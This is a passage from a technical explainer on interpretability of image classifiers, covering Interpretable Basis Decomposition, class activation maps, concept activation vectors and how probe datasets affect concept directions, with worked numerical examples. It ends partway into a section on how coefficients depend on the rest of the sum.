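# Explaining Image Classifier Decisions as Weighted Sums of Concept Vectors

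## How an image classifier turns features into a class score

An image classifier is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Concept-based methods try to explain the classification in terms of things a person would name, such as a hedge or a sofa. Some write the explanation as a weighted sum. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD). The paper's opening example is a photograph that a network had classified as "topiary garden". IBD splits the network's score for that class into parts and names as many of them as it can. The largest named part is "hedge", with 20.99% of the total. Other concepts contribute smaller parts, and 45.97% remains as a residual that matches none of the available concepts.

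The explanation is a sum of contributions to the class score, and in this case the largest contribution has no name. The score can be split this way because of the network's last step, which is also its simplest.

### Features, weights and scores

A classifier of this kind has two parts, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls the encoder and the head. The encoder, which contains nearly all the layers, turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers called the *feature vector*, $a$. The head turns $a$ into a class. In the networks covered here, the head is only the last layer, which is linear.

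For every class, the last layer holds a *class weight vector* $w$, as long as the feature vector, and one extra number, the bias $b$. The *score* of the class, which much of the literature calls the logit, is

$$w \cdot a + b.$$

The dot product $w \cdot a$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that an image has $a = (3, 1, 2)$ and that "topiary garden" has $w = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and $b = -0.5$. The three products are 1.5, −1 and 4. They sum to 4.5, and the bias brings the score to 4.0. Here are the same sums for two invented rivals:

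| Class | $w$ | $b$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| topiary garden | (0.5, −1, 2) | −0.5 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| formal garden | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| golf course | (−1, 2, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The last column comes from *softmax*, the function that turns scores into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total over all classes, so that the results are positive and sum to one (here, up to rounding):

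$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \quad \text{where } z_k \text{ is the score of class } k.$$

Softmax keeps the order of the classes, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The difference between the predicted class's score and a rival's is the *margin*. A feature can raise a class's score and still shrink its margin. In the table, the first feature adds 1.5 to the score of "topiary garden" but 3 to the score of "formal garden", so it shrinks the margin between them by 1.5. IBD explains a single class's score before softmax, which isn't enough to explain why that class beat another. The margin is also a dot product, $(w - w') \cdot a$, plus a difference of biases, where $w'$ is the rival's weight vector. In principle, then, any method that breaks up class weight vectors can break up margins too.

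The score in the example is the sum of 1.5, −1, 4 and the bias. The first three terms come from features one, two and three, but a real network may have two thousand unnamed features. One approach is to name them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compares each unit's activity with regions that people had labelled, and gives the unit the label that fits best. This works for some units, but many respond to several unrelated things, which *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as a reason the field moved on from single neurons. IBD keeps the score as a sum but changes its terms, by rewriting $w$ as a combination of vectors that each stand for a named concept.

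### Where the feature vector comes from

Most image classifiers use one of two kinds of encoder. One is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over the image, layer after layer, and ends with a coarse grid that has a vector at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes several such networks, including ResNet-50, whose final grid is 7 by 7 with a vector of 2,048 entries at each of its 49 positions. *Global average pooling* then averages each entry over the 49 positions to produce one feature vector of 2,048 numbers. The last linear layer takes this vector as input, and its output goes to softmax.

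*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed this kind of pooling to reduce overfitting. Earlier CNNs flattened the grid and sent it through several fully connected layers, whose many weights fit the training images too closely. Averaging has no weights to fit. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, the network's error rate was 11.59% with a fully connected layer, 10.88% when that layer was trained with dropout, which silences random units, and 10.41% with pooling, a modest improvement. The last grid had one channel per class, and the averages went straight into softmax. ResNet puts a linear layer between the averages and softmax, and the weights of that layer are the class weight vectors.

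Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG16 do not end this way. To compare classes across networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of both with pooling and retrained them. An explanation of the altered AlexNet therefore applies to a somewhat different classifier from the original. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) had made the same change in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, using ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. AlexNet's error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%.

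The other common encoder is the vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020). It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The ViT adds one more vector, the *class token*, which does not come from a patch. The network learns the token's starting value in training. Layers of self-attention then update each vector using information from all the others. The final state of the class token is the feature vector, which has 768 entries in ViT-Base and 1,280 in ViT-Huge.

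Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer during the first, large-scale round of training, and a single linear layer when they fine-tuned the network for a particular task. The formula $w \cdot a + b$, with one fixed $w$ per class, applies to the class token only in the fine-tuned network, because the earlier head has a hidden layer between the class token and the class scores.

### The class activation map

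Pooling is an average and the score is a dot product, and the two operations can trade places. Write $A_{xy}$ for the vector at grid position $(x, y)$ and $N$ for the number of positions. Then

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} A_{xy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} w \cdot A_{xy}.$$

On the right-hand side, each position has its own number, $w \cdot A_{xy}$, and these numbers form the *class activation map* (CAM). In the small example, suppose the grid has two positions, with $A_{xy} = (1, 0, 4)$ on the left and $(5, 2, 0)$ on the right, which average to $(3, 1, 2)$ as before. The "topiary garden" weights give 8.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right. These average to 4.5, and nearly all of that score comes from the left half of the picture.

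In the 2015 paper that introduced the map, Zhou and colleagues summed over positions instead of averaging as in the formula above, which only changes the scale. They set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy, then enlarged the map to the size of the image and showed it as a heatmap. To test whether the bright regions fall on the right object, they drew boxes around those regions and scored the boxes on ImageNet's localisation task. Their best network, trained without boxes, had an error of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. A network similar to theirs had reached 26.7% with boxes, so the maps indicate location well but not precisely. The class token of a ViT is not an average of patch vectors, so the average and dot product cannot be exchanged in this way.

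The map shows only location. Zhou and colleagues show one photograph with the maps for several classes, where the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part of the building and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. A viewer may guess that the curve of the roof counted for "dome", or perhaps its colour or the sky behind it, and the map is consistent with each guess because it keeps only the total score at each position. In the two-position example, the left half scored 8.5, with 0.5 from the first feature, nothing from the second and 8 from the third, but the map shows only the 8.5. IBD was meant to supply the missing breakdown. Zhou and colleagues argue that heatmaps cannot show a user which concepts the network detected, and Fel and colleagues make the same complaint about attribution methods more broadly, which show "where" but not "what".

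Some evidence suggests that the gap matters to users. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study with 50 participants and two networks. The pictures showed an object, such as a cab, with a written caption at the bottom. One network relied on the object and the other on the caption, and participants had to work out which network used which. With heatmaps, 52% got it right, which is about chance. With scores for named concepts, they almost always got it right. The heatmaps came from gradient methods, not CAM, and the concept scores were not weighted sums, so the result supports naming concepts in general more than it supports any particular method of doing so.

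### Concepts as directions

To replace anonymous features with named concepts, IBD and related methods assume that a concept such as "hedge" corresponds to a direction in the space of feature vectors. This direction is given by a *concept vector* $q$, and the larger the dot product $q \cdot a$, the more strongly the image's features express "hedge". Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

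The guess that concepts correspond to directions has some support at the last layer. The layer computes each class score as a dot product between the image's features and a weight vector for that class, so each class already has a direction. It is still an open question whether simpler concepts, which the network wasn't trained to output, have directions too.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this on 46 vision encoders, using pooled features from the CNNs and the class token from the ViTs. They studied changes in a concept, such as the step from two to three, within one kind of image at a time (dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or rendered spheres). They paired each "two" with a similar "three", subtracted one feature vector from the other, and measured whether these differences were more closely aligned than differences between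 random pairs. Within each kind of image, the alignment was better than chance in every case. A direction found in one kind of image carried over to another in only 46.9% of cases, and in 18.3% for the change from dry to wet.

Even those figures slightly overstate the support for the hypothesis, because a weak alignment can count as "better than chance". In one supervised model, the two-to-three direction from dots had an average cosine of 0.50 with other pairs of dots (1 would be perfect alignment) and only 0.04 with pairs of fingers, which still passed the test. A SigLIP model, from a family trained on images with text, reached 0.28 on the same comparison. IBD's concepts describe whether a thing is present, not a change from one value to another, so the results do not transfer exactly. Still, they suggest that a "hedge" direction learned from photographs of gardens should work for similar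 photographs but may not work for drawings.

Fel and colleagues doubt the hypothesis that concepts are directions. They started from a strong form of it, in which a network has far more concept directions than dimensions, nearly at right angles to each other, with only a few active at once. They fitted 32,000 such directions to DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. The directions accounted for over 88% of the variation but clustered more than the strong form allows. Fel and colleagues hypothesize instead that a concept is a bounded region around a typical example. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) lists a milder alternative, in which a concept takes up a subspace of several dimensions. A weighted sum of concept vectors requires only that each concept it names has a usable direction, which is a much weaker assumption than the strong form.

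Finding such a direction requires images labelled with the concept, and a few datasets recur in this literature. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) introduces Places365, which has 1.8 million training photographs in 365 scene classes and is used to train the classifiers being explained. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes ADE20K, a set of about 25,000 scenes in which a single annotator outlined and named the objects and many of their parts. Broden, which Zhou and colleagues assembled for Network Dissection, combines ADE20K with four other datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, most of them labelled pixel by pixel. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and Caltech lists 312 yes-or-no attributes for each image, including belly colour.

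## Concept vectors: how a named concept becomes a direction

A concept vector $q$ is a list of numbers with the same length as the feature vector. In IBD, Zhou and colleagues train a small classifier for each concept to detect whether that concept, such as hedge, is present at a given spot. They then turn the classifier's weights into the concept vector.

### Training a concept vector

The labels are Broden's pixel-by-pixel outlines, but the classifier's input is the vector $A_{xy}$ at one position of the network's last convolutional grid, so the labels have to fit that grid. Zhou and colleagues shrink each outline by nearest-neighbour sampling, which gives each grid cell the labels of a single pixel. With a 7 by 7 grid and a 224 by 224 image, a cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, and the labels can miss an object much smaller than that. A cell can also carry several labels, because a pixel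 on a cat's leg counts as both "cat" and "leg". Zhou and colleagues therefore train each concept's classifier independently rather than making the concepts compete for a position.

The classifier is a logistic regression,

$$h(A_{xy}) = \sigma(v \cdot A_{xy} + u), \quad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

with one weight vector $v$ and one offset $u$ per concept. Its output is an estimated probability that the concept is present at that position.

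Hedges cover few positions in few pictures, so a classifier that always predicted "no hedge" would be right nearly everywhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore resample the training set to one positive for every 20 negatives. They then run five rounds of hard negative mining, which finds the negatives the current classifier handles worst and trains on those. For "hedge", a clipped bush is a harder negative than a patch of sky. If all the negatives were as easy as sky, a vector for "green" would separate them from hedges almost as well as a vector for "hedge".

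The last step centres the weights and scales them to length one:

$$q = \frac{v - \bar{v}}{\lVert v - \bar{v} \rVert}.$$

The length of $v$ depends on incidental details of training, and dividing it out puts all the concepts on the same scale. Zhou and colleagues do not say what the mean $\bar{v}$ is taken over. It may be the mean of the entries of $v$, in which case the entries of $q$ sum to zero and raising every feature by the same amount leaves $q \cdot a$ unchanged. Or it may be the average of all the concepts' weight vectors, in which case $q$ would measure how "hedge" differs from the average concept, and adding concepts to the vocabulary would change it. Either way, $q$ points in a somewhat different direction from $v$ and omits the offset $u$. A positive $q \cdot a$ therefore doesn't mean that the classifier would label the concept as present, although a larger value still means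 more evidence for the concept.

The concept classifier works on single positions, while IBD applies $q$ to the pooled feature vector. Average pooling makes this valid, as it does for the class activation map. It also makes a concept's contribution depend on its size, so a hedge that fills a quarter of the picture counts roughly a quarter as much as one that fills all of it.

Zhou and colleagues wanted high-level concepts, so they kept only Broden's objects and parts and dropped any with fewer than ten images. That left 660 concepts from about 30,000 images. The vocabulary has no colours, textures, materials or whole scenes, so if a network recognises a class partly by its colour, IBD has no vector for that colour.

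To check the classifiers, Zhou and colleagues measured their average precision. This takes all the positions in order of the classifier's output, works out at each true "hedge" what share of the positions so far are correct, and averages those shares. The mean over all concepts is the mAP:

| Network (trained on Places365) | mAP of concept classifiers |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.625 |
| VGG16 | 0.691 |
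| ResNet18 | 0.784 |
| ResNet50 | 0.804 |

Concepts are easier to detect from the features of the deeper networks. An average precision of 0.804 is harder to judge in absolute terms, because the metric depends on how common the concept is. A random ordering would score roughly the proportion of positive images, which Zhou and colleagues do not report for their validation set. The figures also describe the classifiers before centring, not the finished concept vectors.

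Each set of concept vectors is specific to one network, because another network's features represent different things. CSAILVision's *IBD* code therefore includes a separate script for training new vectors.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) uses the word "basis" loosely. In mathematics, a basis has as many vectors as the space has dimensions. IBD's 660 vectors are too many for ResNet18, whose feature vector has 512 entries, and too few for ResNet50, which has 2,048. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) notes both possibilities, and also that the vectors need not be at right angles to each other. The vectors for "hedge" and "bush" may well point in similar directions, in which case evidence for one is partly evidence for the other. IBD uses only some of the concepts for each class, which eases the problem of having too many vectors.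 *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which reuses IBD's vectors in a comparison, assumes that the vectors selected for each class are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

### Single units and concept activation vectors

Each entry of the feature vector also gives a direction without further training, the one in which only that entry changes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues name these directions by finding the label that best fits each entry, or unit. They mark the places where the unit's activity is in its top 0.5%. A label's score is the area these places share with the label's outlined regions, divided by the total area that either covers. A unit counts as a detector if its best label scores above 0.04, a lenient threshold.

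Random directions match fewer distinct concepts than single units do. Bau and colleagues showed this by randomly rotating the feature space formed by the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network classifies exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Directions that match a concept are therefore uncommon and have to be searched for. IBD's training searches all directions, including single units, since all of $v$'s weight can fall on one entry.

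Network Dissection starts from a direction and may fail to find a name for it, whereas IBD always returns a direction for the concept it is given, even if the network barely represents that concept.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is more similar to IBD's concept vectors. It comes from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that appeared at the same time as IBD. Someone collects images that show a concept and images that don't, feeds both through the network and fits a linear classifier to the features. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Yeh and colleagues point out that IBD computes its vectors the same way, and that the methods differ in which layer they work at (any layer for TCAV, the second-to-last for IBD) and in how they use the vector.

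TCAV tests one concept at a time by moving an image's features a tiny step along the CAV and checking whether the class score rises. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it does, and the concept counts as relevant if that share differs significantly from the shares for random "concepts". At the layer that IBD explains, the class score is $w \cdot a + b$, so a step along $q$ changes it at the rate $w \cdot q$, which is the same for every image. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1. It gives the sign of the concept's effect on the class, but not how much of the score the concept accounts for, which IBD's weighted sum is meant to measure.

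### Detecting a concept and encoding it

TCAV takes a small step along the CAV, but the direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the direction in which the features move when the concept appears. This problem also applies to IBD.

Two features are enough to show it. Suppose that a hedge raises the first feature by an amount $\alpha$ and does nothing to the second, while bright light raises both by $\beta$:

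$$a = \alpha\,(1, 0) + \beta\,(1, 1).$$

| Picture | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Features $a$ | $(1, -1) \cdot a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, no hedge | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Dim, hedge | 2 | 1 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Bright, hedge | 2 | 3 | (5, 3) | 2 |

The first feature has the same value for the first two pictures. Subtracting the second feature from it removes the effect of the light and leaves exactly $\alpha$, so the best detector is $v = (1, -1)$. This detector gives a weight of −1 to a feature that hedges do not affect. When a hedge appears, the features move along $(1, 0)$, which is 45 degrees away from the detector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* calls $(1, 0)$ the encoding direction and $(1, -1)$ the decoding direction.

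Suppose a class has the weight vector $w = (0.5, 1)$. One more unit of hedge raises its score by 0.5. A step along the detector changes the score by $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so a test that moves the features this way would wrongly indicate that hedges lower the score.

IBD builds its concept vectors from detectors, so the same trap is open to it. Leave centring and scaling aside, and suppose that "hedge" is the only concept in the vocabulary. IBD allows only positive coefficients, and since $w \cdot v$ is negative, the best it can do is to leave "hedge" out. Add a second concept, "bright light", whose detector is $(0, 1)$, and the picture changes:

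$$(0.5, 1) = 0.5\,(1, -1) + 1.5\,(0, 1).$$

"Hedge" now has a coefficient of 0.5, which is exactly what a unit of hedge adds to the score. This is no accident of the numbers. Write $e_j$ for the encoding direction of concept $j$, and suppose that each detector gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the others. Multiplying both sides of IBD's sum by $e_j$ then gives

$$w \cdot e_j = s_j + r \cdot e_j,$$

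where $s_j$ is the coefficient and $r$ the residual. On the left is the concept's real effect on the score. The coefficient equals it only if the residual has no component along the concept's encoding direction. With "hedge" alone in the vocabulary, the coefficient was 0, and the whole effect of 0.5 was sitting in the residual. So a coefficient depends on whether the vocabulary also covers the things that the detector had to subtract, and a list of objects and parts has no entry for bright light.

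*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs* therefore argues that an explanation needs both directions. The decoding direction locates the concept in the image, but it doesn't settle whether the classifier makes any use of it. For that one has to vary the concept along its encoding direction and see how the output responds. The paper estimates the encoding direction with a formula from earlier work. If $z = v \cdot a$ is the detector's reading, then

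$$\hat{e} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, z)}{\mathrm{var}(z)},$$

which amounts to asking how far each feature typically moves when the reading goes up by one. In the example, $z = \alpha$, and if hedges and light are independent the formula returns $(1, 0)$, as it should.

The paper's method learns the two directions together, without concept labels. It finds the detectors by grouping similar feature vectors, uses the network's predictions to guide the search towards concepts that affect them, and names the concepts afterwards with Network Dissection. To explain a decision, it multiplies the concept's effect on the class, $w \cdot \hat{e}$, by the detector's reading at each position. IBD multiplies the same kind of reading by a coefficient from its weighted sum of concept vectors.

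The formula assumes that everything else in the picture varies independently of the concept, which isn't true of photographs. Suppose hedges tend to appear in bright pictures, and the covariance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is half the variance of $\alpha$. The estimate becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the apparent effect of a hedge on the class score rises from 0.5 to 1.25 because it now includes some of the effect of sunlight.

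### One concept, two datasets

If a detector is shaped by what it has to subtract, training it on different images should produce a different detector. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used two probe datasets, the ADE20K and Pascal images in Broden, and chose 32 concepts that are reasonably common in both. For each concept, they learned one concept activation vector per dataset from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. If a concept had one direction in this network, its two vectors should have been nearly parallel, with a cosine near 1.

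The mean cosine between the ADE20K and Pascal vectors for the same concept was about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in a table). It was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero, so for many single concepts the agreement is hard to tell from chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured each vector's AUC, the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. The means were 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal, so poor training doesn't explain the low agreement.

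So both vectors detect the concept, and they are nearly at right angles. The two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second dataset has fog as its nuisance instead of light, and fog raises the first feature and lowers the second by the same amount. The best detector is then $(1, 1)$, at exactly 90 degrees to $(1, -1)$, although a hedge still moves the features along $(1, 0)$. A low cosine between detectors therefore means that the detecting direction depends partly on the probe dataset, but it doesn't prove that the network encodes the concept in two ways. The explanation also depends on the probe dataset. For the class with weights $(0.5, 1)$, an explanation with "hedge" as its only concept would leave hedges out if it used the vector from the first dataset and include them if it used the vector from the second.

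Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that their datasets differ in this way. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. The Pascal images that the network classifies as bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while the ADE20K images show the whole room.

Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of dataset. Of 123 units that Network Dissection could name with either dataset, 60 got very different names according to the main text and 69 according to the appendix. Unit 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts they were named after, so units that respond to several things probably don't explain most of the differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a plain weighted sum of concept labels to the network's predictions. For the class "hockey arena", the largest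 terms were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one dataset, and "plaything" and "road" with the other.

They did not compare IBD's own vectors across datasets, and these may depend less on the probe images for two reasons. IBD learns from outlined regions instead of whole images, so the rest of the room has less influence on the vector for "bed". It also trains on ADE20K and Pascal together, so a concept that occurs in both gets a vector that has to work for both. The vectors still depend on the probe images, however, and pooling the datasets does not help with a concept that only one of them labels.

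The choice of *negative* examples matters as much as the choice of positive ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the CAV as a random vector whose distribution depends on the images that someone happened to collect. For one common variant, the CAV is the mean feature vector of the concept images minus the mean of the non-concept images. Its expected value and its covariance are

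$$\mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{other}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{other}}}{n_{\text{other}}},$$

where the $\mu$ are the means of the two groups, the $\Sigma$ their covariances and the $n$ the numbers of images. The second expression shrinks as the collection grows, so more images make the CAV steadier. The first doesn't change with the number of images, and half of it comes from a set that Schnoor and colleagues call "rather arbitrary".

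In the two-feature example, bright pictures with hedges average $(5, 3)$. Subtracting the average for bright pictures without hedges, $(3, 3)$, gives the CAV $(2, 0)$, which is the true encoding direction. Subtracting the average for dim interiors, $(1, 1)$, instead gives $(4, 2)$, which mixes hedges with daylight, and adding more interiors would not correct this.

Schnoor and colleagues also built an attack that alters the CAV to raise or lower the concept's apparent effect on chosen classes. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack moved the scores as intended. Because it is a deliberate worst case, it doesn't show how far an ordinary careless choice of negatives would move the result. Their formulas don't cover IBD's logistic regression directly, though they show that ridge regression, another standard way to fit a CAV, gives nearly the same direction when its penalty is large. IBD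 does pick its negatives by a fixed rule, hard negative mining, which selects the examples that most resemble the concept, but the negatives it finds for a concept such as "hedge" still depend on what Broden contains.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first, which would be odd if beds were harder to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a ResNet18. They scored concepts and scene classes by *normalised* average precision, which treats each as if it appeared in one image in 365. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On the CUB bird dataset, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

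These numbers are not directly comparable with the mAP of about 0.8 that Zhou and colleagues report, because Zhou and colleagues scored grid positions and Ramaswamy and colleagues scored whole images. The assumed rarity of positives alone also makes a large difference. If a classifier's "yes" answers are right 80% of the time with 20 negatives for each positive, they would be right only 18% of the time with 364 negatives for each positive. The relevant comparison is between concepts and classes within one study, where the gap is wide.

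IBD might still pick out the few concepts that are easy to learn. To find out, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran it on ten randomly chosen scene classes and looked at the five concepts with the largest coefficients. In all ten classes at least one of the five was harder to learn than the class itself, and in some all five were. Four of the ten, with normalised average precision in per cent:

| Scene class | Five concepts with the largest coefficients |
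|---|---|
| bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| kitchen (33.9) | work surface (24.8), stove (18.2), cabinet (10.3), refrigerator (8.8), doorframe (2.8) |
| water park (38.3) | roller coaster (73.0), hot tub (59.1), playground (44.9), ride (38.0), swimming pool (36.7) |
| indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5), patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |

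A linear classifier on the network's features finds kitchens far more reliably than it finds refrigerators, so it is doubtful that the network uses refrigerators to identify kitchens, though a person might well describe a kitchen that way. The indoor store explanation has the opposite problem, because "shanties" is very easy to learn but makes no sense as an ingredient of a shop. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

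The argument is weaker than it first looks because the comparison favors the Places365 classes. They had nearly 5,000 training photographs each on average, and training shaped the network's last features so that a linear layer could separate them. A Broden concept may have little more than ten positive images, from a different collection. Some of the low scores probably reflect a shortage of labels rather than a gap in what the network represents. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet doesn't seem to have put the concepts at a further disadvantage, since Ramaswamy and colleagues report that Places365 features made no significant difference. But even if the network represents refrigerators well, a vector learned from too few examples may not point at them, and an explanation that labels that vector "refrigerator" is then still wrong.

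### Better probe data and fewer concepts

The advice that Ramaswamy and colleagues draw from these results is to choose a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, and to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. (They also suggest keeping an explanation to 32 concepts or fewer, on the strength of a study with human participants.)

Ramaswamy and colleagues offer a way to check how well a probe dataset suits a network. They keep the network's features, reset its last layer, and retrain that layer on the probe images to reproduce the original network's answers. The resulting accuracy shows how much of the network's behaviour one could learn from that dataset with the best possible access to the network's features. For the Places365 network, it was 63.7% with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K. For a bird classifier probed with CUB images, which resemble its training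 data, it was 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds on what a concept-based explanation can capture. They aren't strict upper bounds for IBD, because it takes the class weight vectors directly from the network instead of relearning them. But they still show that ADE20K suits the Places365 network better than Pascal does.

Following the second piece of advice would remove all five of IBD's leading concepts for "kitchen" and all five for "bathroom". Replacements would have to come from concepts that IBD had ranked lower, and if none were suitable, the residual would grow. IBD would be left with fewer but more trustworthy names.

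Both remedies would be easier with more labelled images. Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that so few large datasets have concept labels that researchers mostly use Broden or CUB, whatever network they want to explain. Some later methods avoid the need for labelled images by taking their concept vectors from text.

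## The weighted sum: decomposing a class weight vector

Once each concept has a vector, IBD can rewrite a class in terms of concepts. Zhou and colleagues express the class weight vector as

$$w = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r,$$

where each $q_i$ is a concept vector, $s_i$ is its coefficient and $r$ is the residual. The equation holds for any coefficients whatever, because $r$ is just the difference between $w$ and the rest of the sum. IBD looks for the coefficients that make $r$ as short as possible. This is a least-squares problem, since the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (A short residual can still carry a good deal of an image's score, if the features it puts weight on happen to be large.)

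Suppose that a classifier uses three features and that its weight vector for the class "garden" is $w = (3, 2, 1)$. The vocabulary has two concepts, "hedge" with the vector $(1, 0, 0)$ and "flower" with $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Both concept vectors have length one. Their third entries are zero, so no weighted sum of them can produce the 1 in the third entry of $w$.

At the best coefficients, the residual is at right angles to both concept vectors. If it weren't, a little more or a little less of one of them would shorten it. Setting both dot products to zero gives one equation per concept:

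$$s_{\text{hedge}} + 0.6\, s_{\text{flower}} = 3, \qquad 0.6\, s_{\text{hedge}} + s_{\text{flower}} = 3.4.$$

The numbers on the right are $w \cdot q$ for each concept, and 0.6 is the dot product of the two concept vectors with each other. The solution is 1.5 for "hedge" and 2.5 for "flower", with $r = (0, 0, 1)$. For any number of concepts, put the concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$. The best coefficients are then

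$$s = C^{+} w,$$

where $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$. When no column is a weighted sum of the others, $C^{+} = (C^{\top} C)^{-1} C^{\top}$, which solves the same kind of equations as above.

Applying this formula to the whole vocabulary would not explain much. IBD has more concept vectors than ResNet18 has features, so unless many of the vectors are redundant, they can reproduce almost any weight vector exactly (or all but one direction of it, depending on what the centring step subtracts). The residual would vanish, but the explanation would have 660 terms, many of them negative, and the formula would fit a vector of random numbers just as well. Zhou and colleagues therefore require every coefficient to be positive and limit the sum to a few concepts.

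### The greedy algorithm

Yeh and colleagues restate IBD, with both restrictions, as a single problem:

$$\min_{s} \Big\lVert w - \sum_j s_j q_j \Big\rVert \quad \text{with every } s_j \ge 0 \text{ and at most } n \text{ of them above zero.}$$

Solving this exactly could mean trying every possible set of concepts. With 660 concepts and room for seven, there are about $10^{16}$ sets. IBD instead builds the set one concept at a time:

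1. Start with no concepts, so that the residual is $w$ itself.
2. Take each unused concept in turn, add it to the ones already chosen, and find the positive coefficients that make the residual shortest.
3. Keep the concept that left the shortest residual, along with the new coefficients for all the chosen concepts.
4. Go back to step 2 for the next concept.

For seven concepts, this takes about 4,600 small least-squares fits per class. The algorithm is *greedy* because each round adds the concept that most improves the fit at that step, and it never checks whether a different start would have led to a better set.

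For the garden, the possible sums are:

| Concepts in the sum | Hedge | Flower | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | (3, 2, 1) | 3.74 |
| hedge | 3 | – | (0, 2, 1) | 2.24 |
| flower | – | 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72, 1) | 1.56 |
| hedge and flower | 1.5 | 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |

The first round picks "flower", with a coefficient of 3.4, because it leaves a shorter residual than "hedge". Since all concept vectors have length one, the first round always picks the concept with the largest $w \cdot q$. The second round adds "hedge" and refits both coefficients, which lowers the coefficient of "flower" from 3.4 to 2.5.

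Zhou and colleagues give a rule for adding a concept but not for stopping. The restriction to positive coefficients sets one limit, because the sum can't improve once no remaining concept's vector has a positive dot product with the residual. With a vocabulary of 660 concepts, the list would probably become too long to read well before that point, so the number of concepts needs a cap. Neither the paper nor the README of CSAILVision's code states the cap. The "topiary garden" explanation suggests that it is seven, since it lists seven concepts whose shares, together with the residual's, add up to 99.99%, which leaves practically no room for an eighth. Other classes may have more or fewer.

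### A coefficient depends on the rest of the sum

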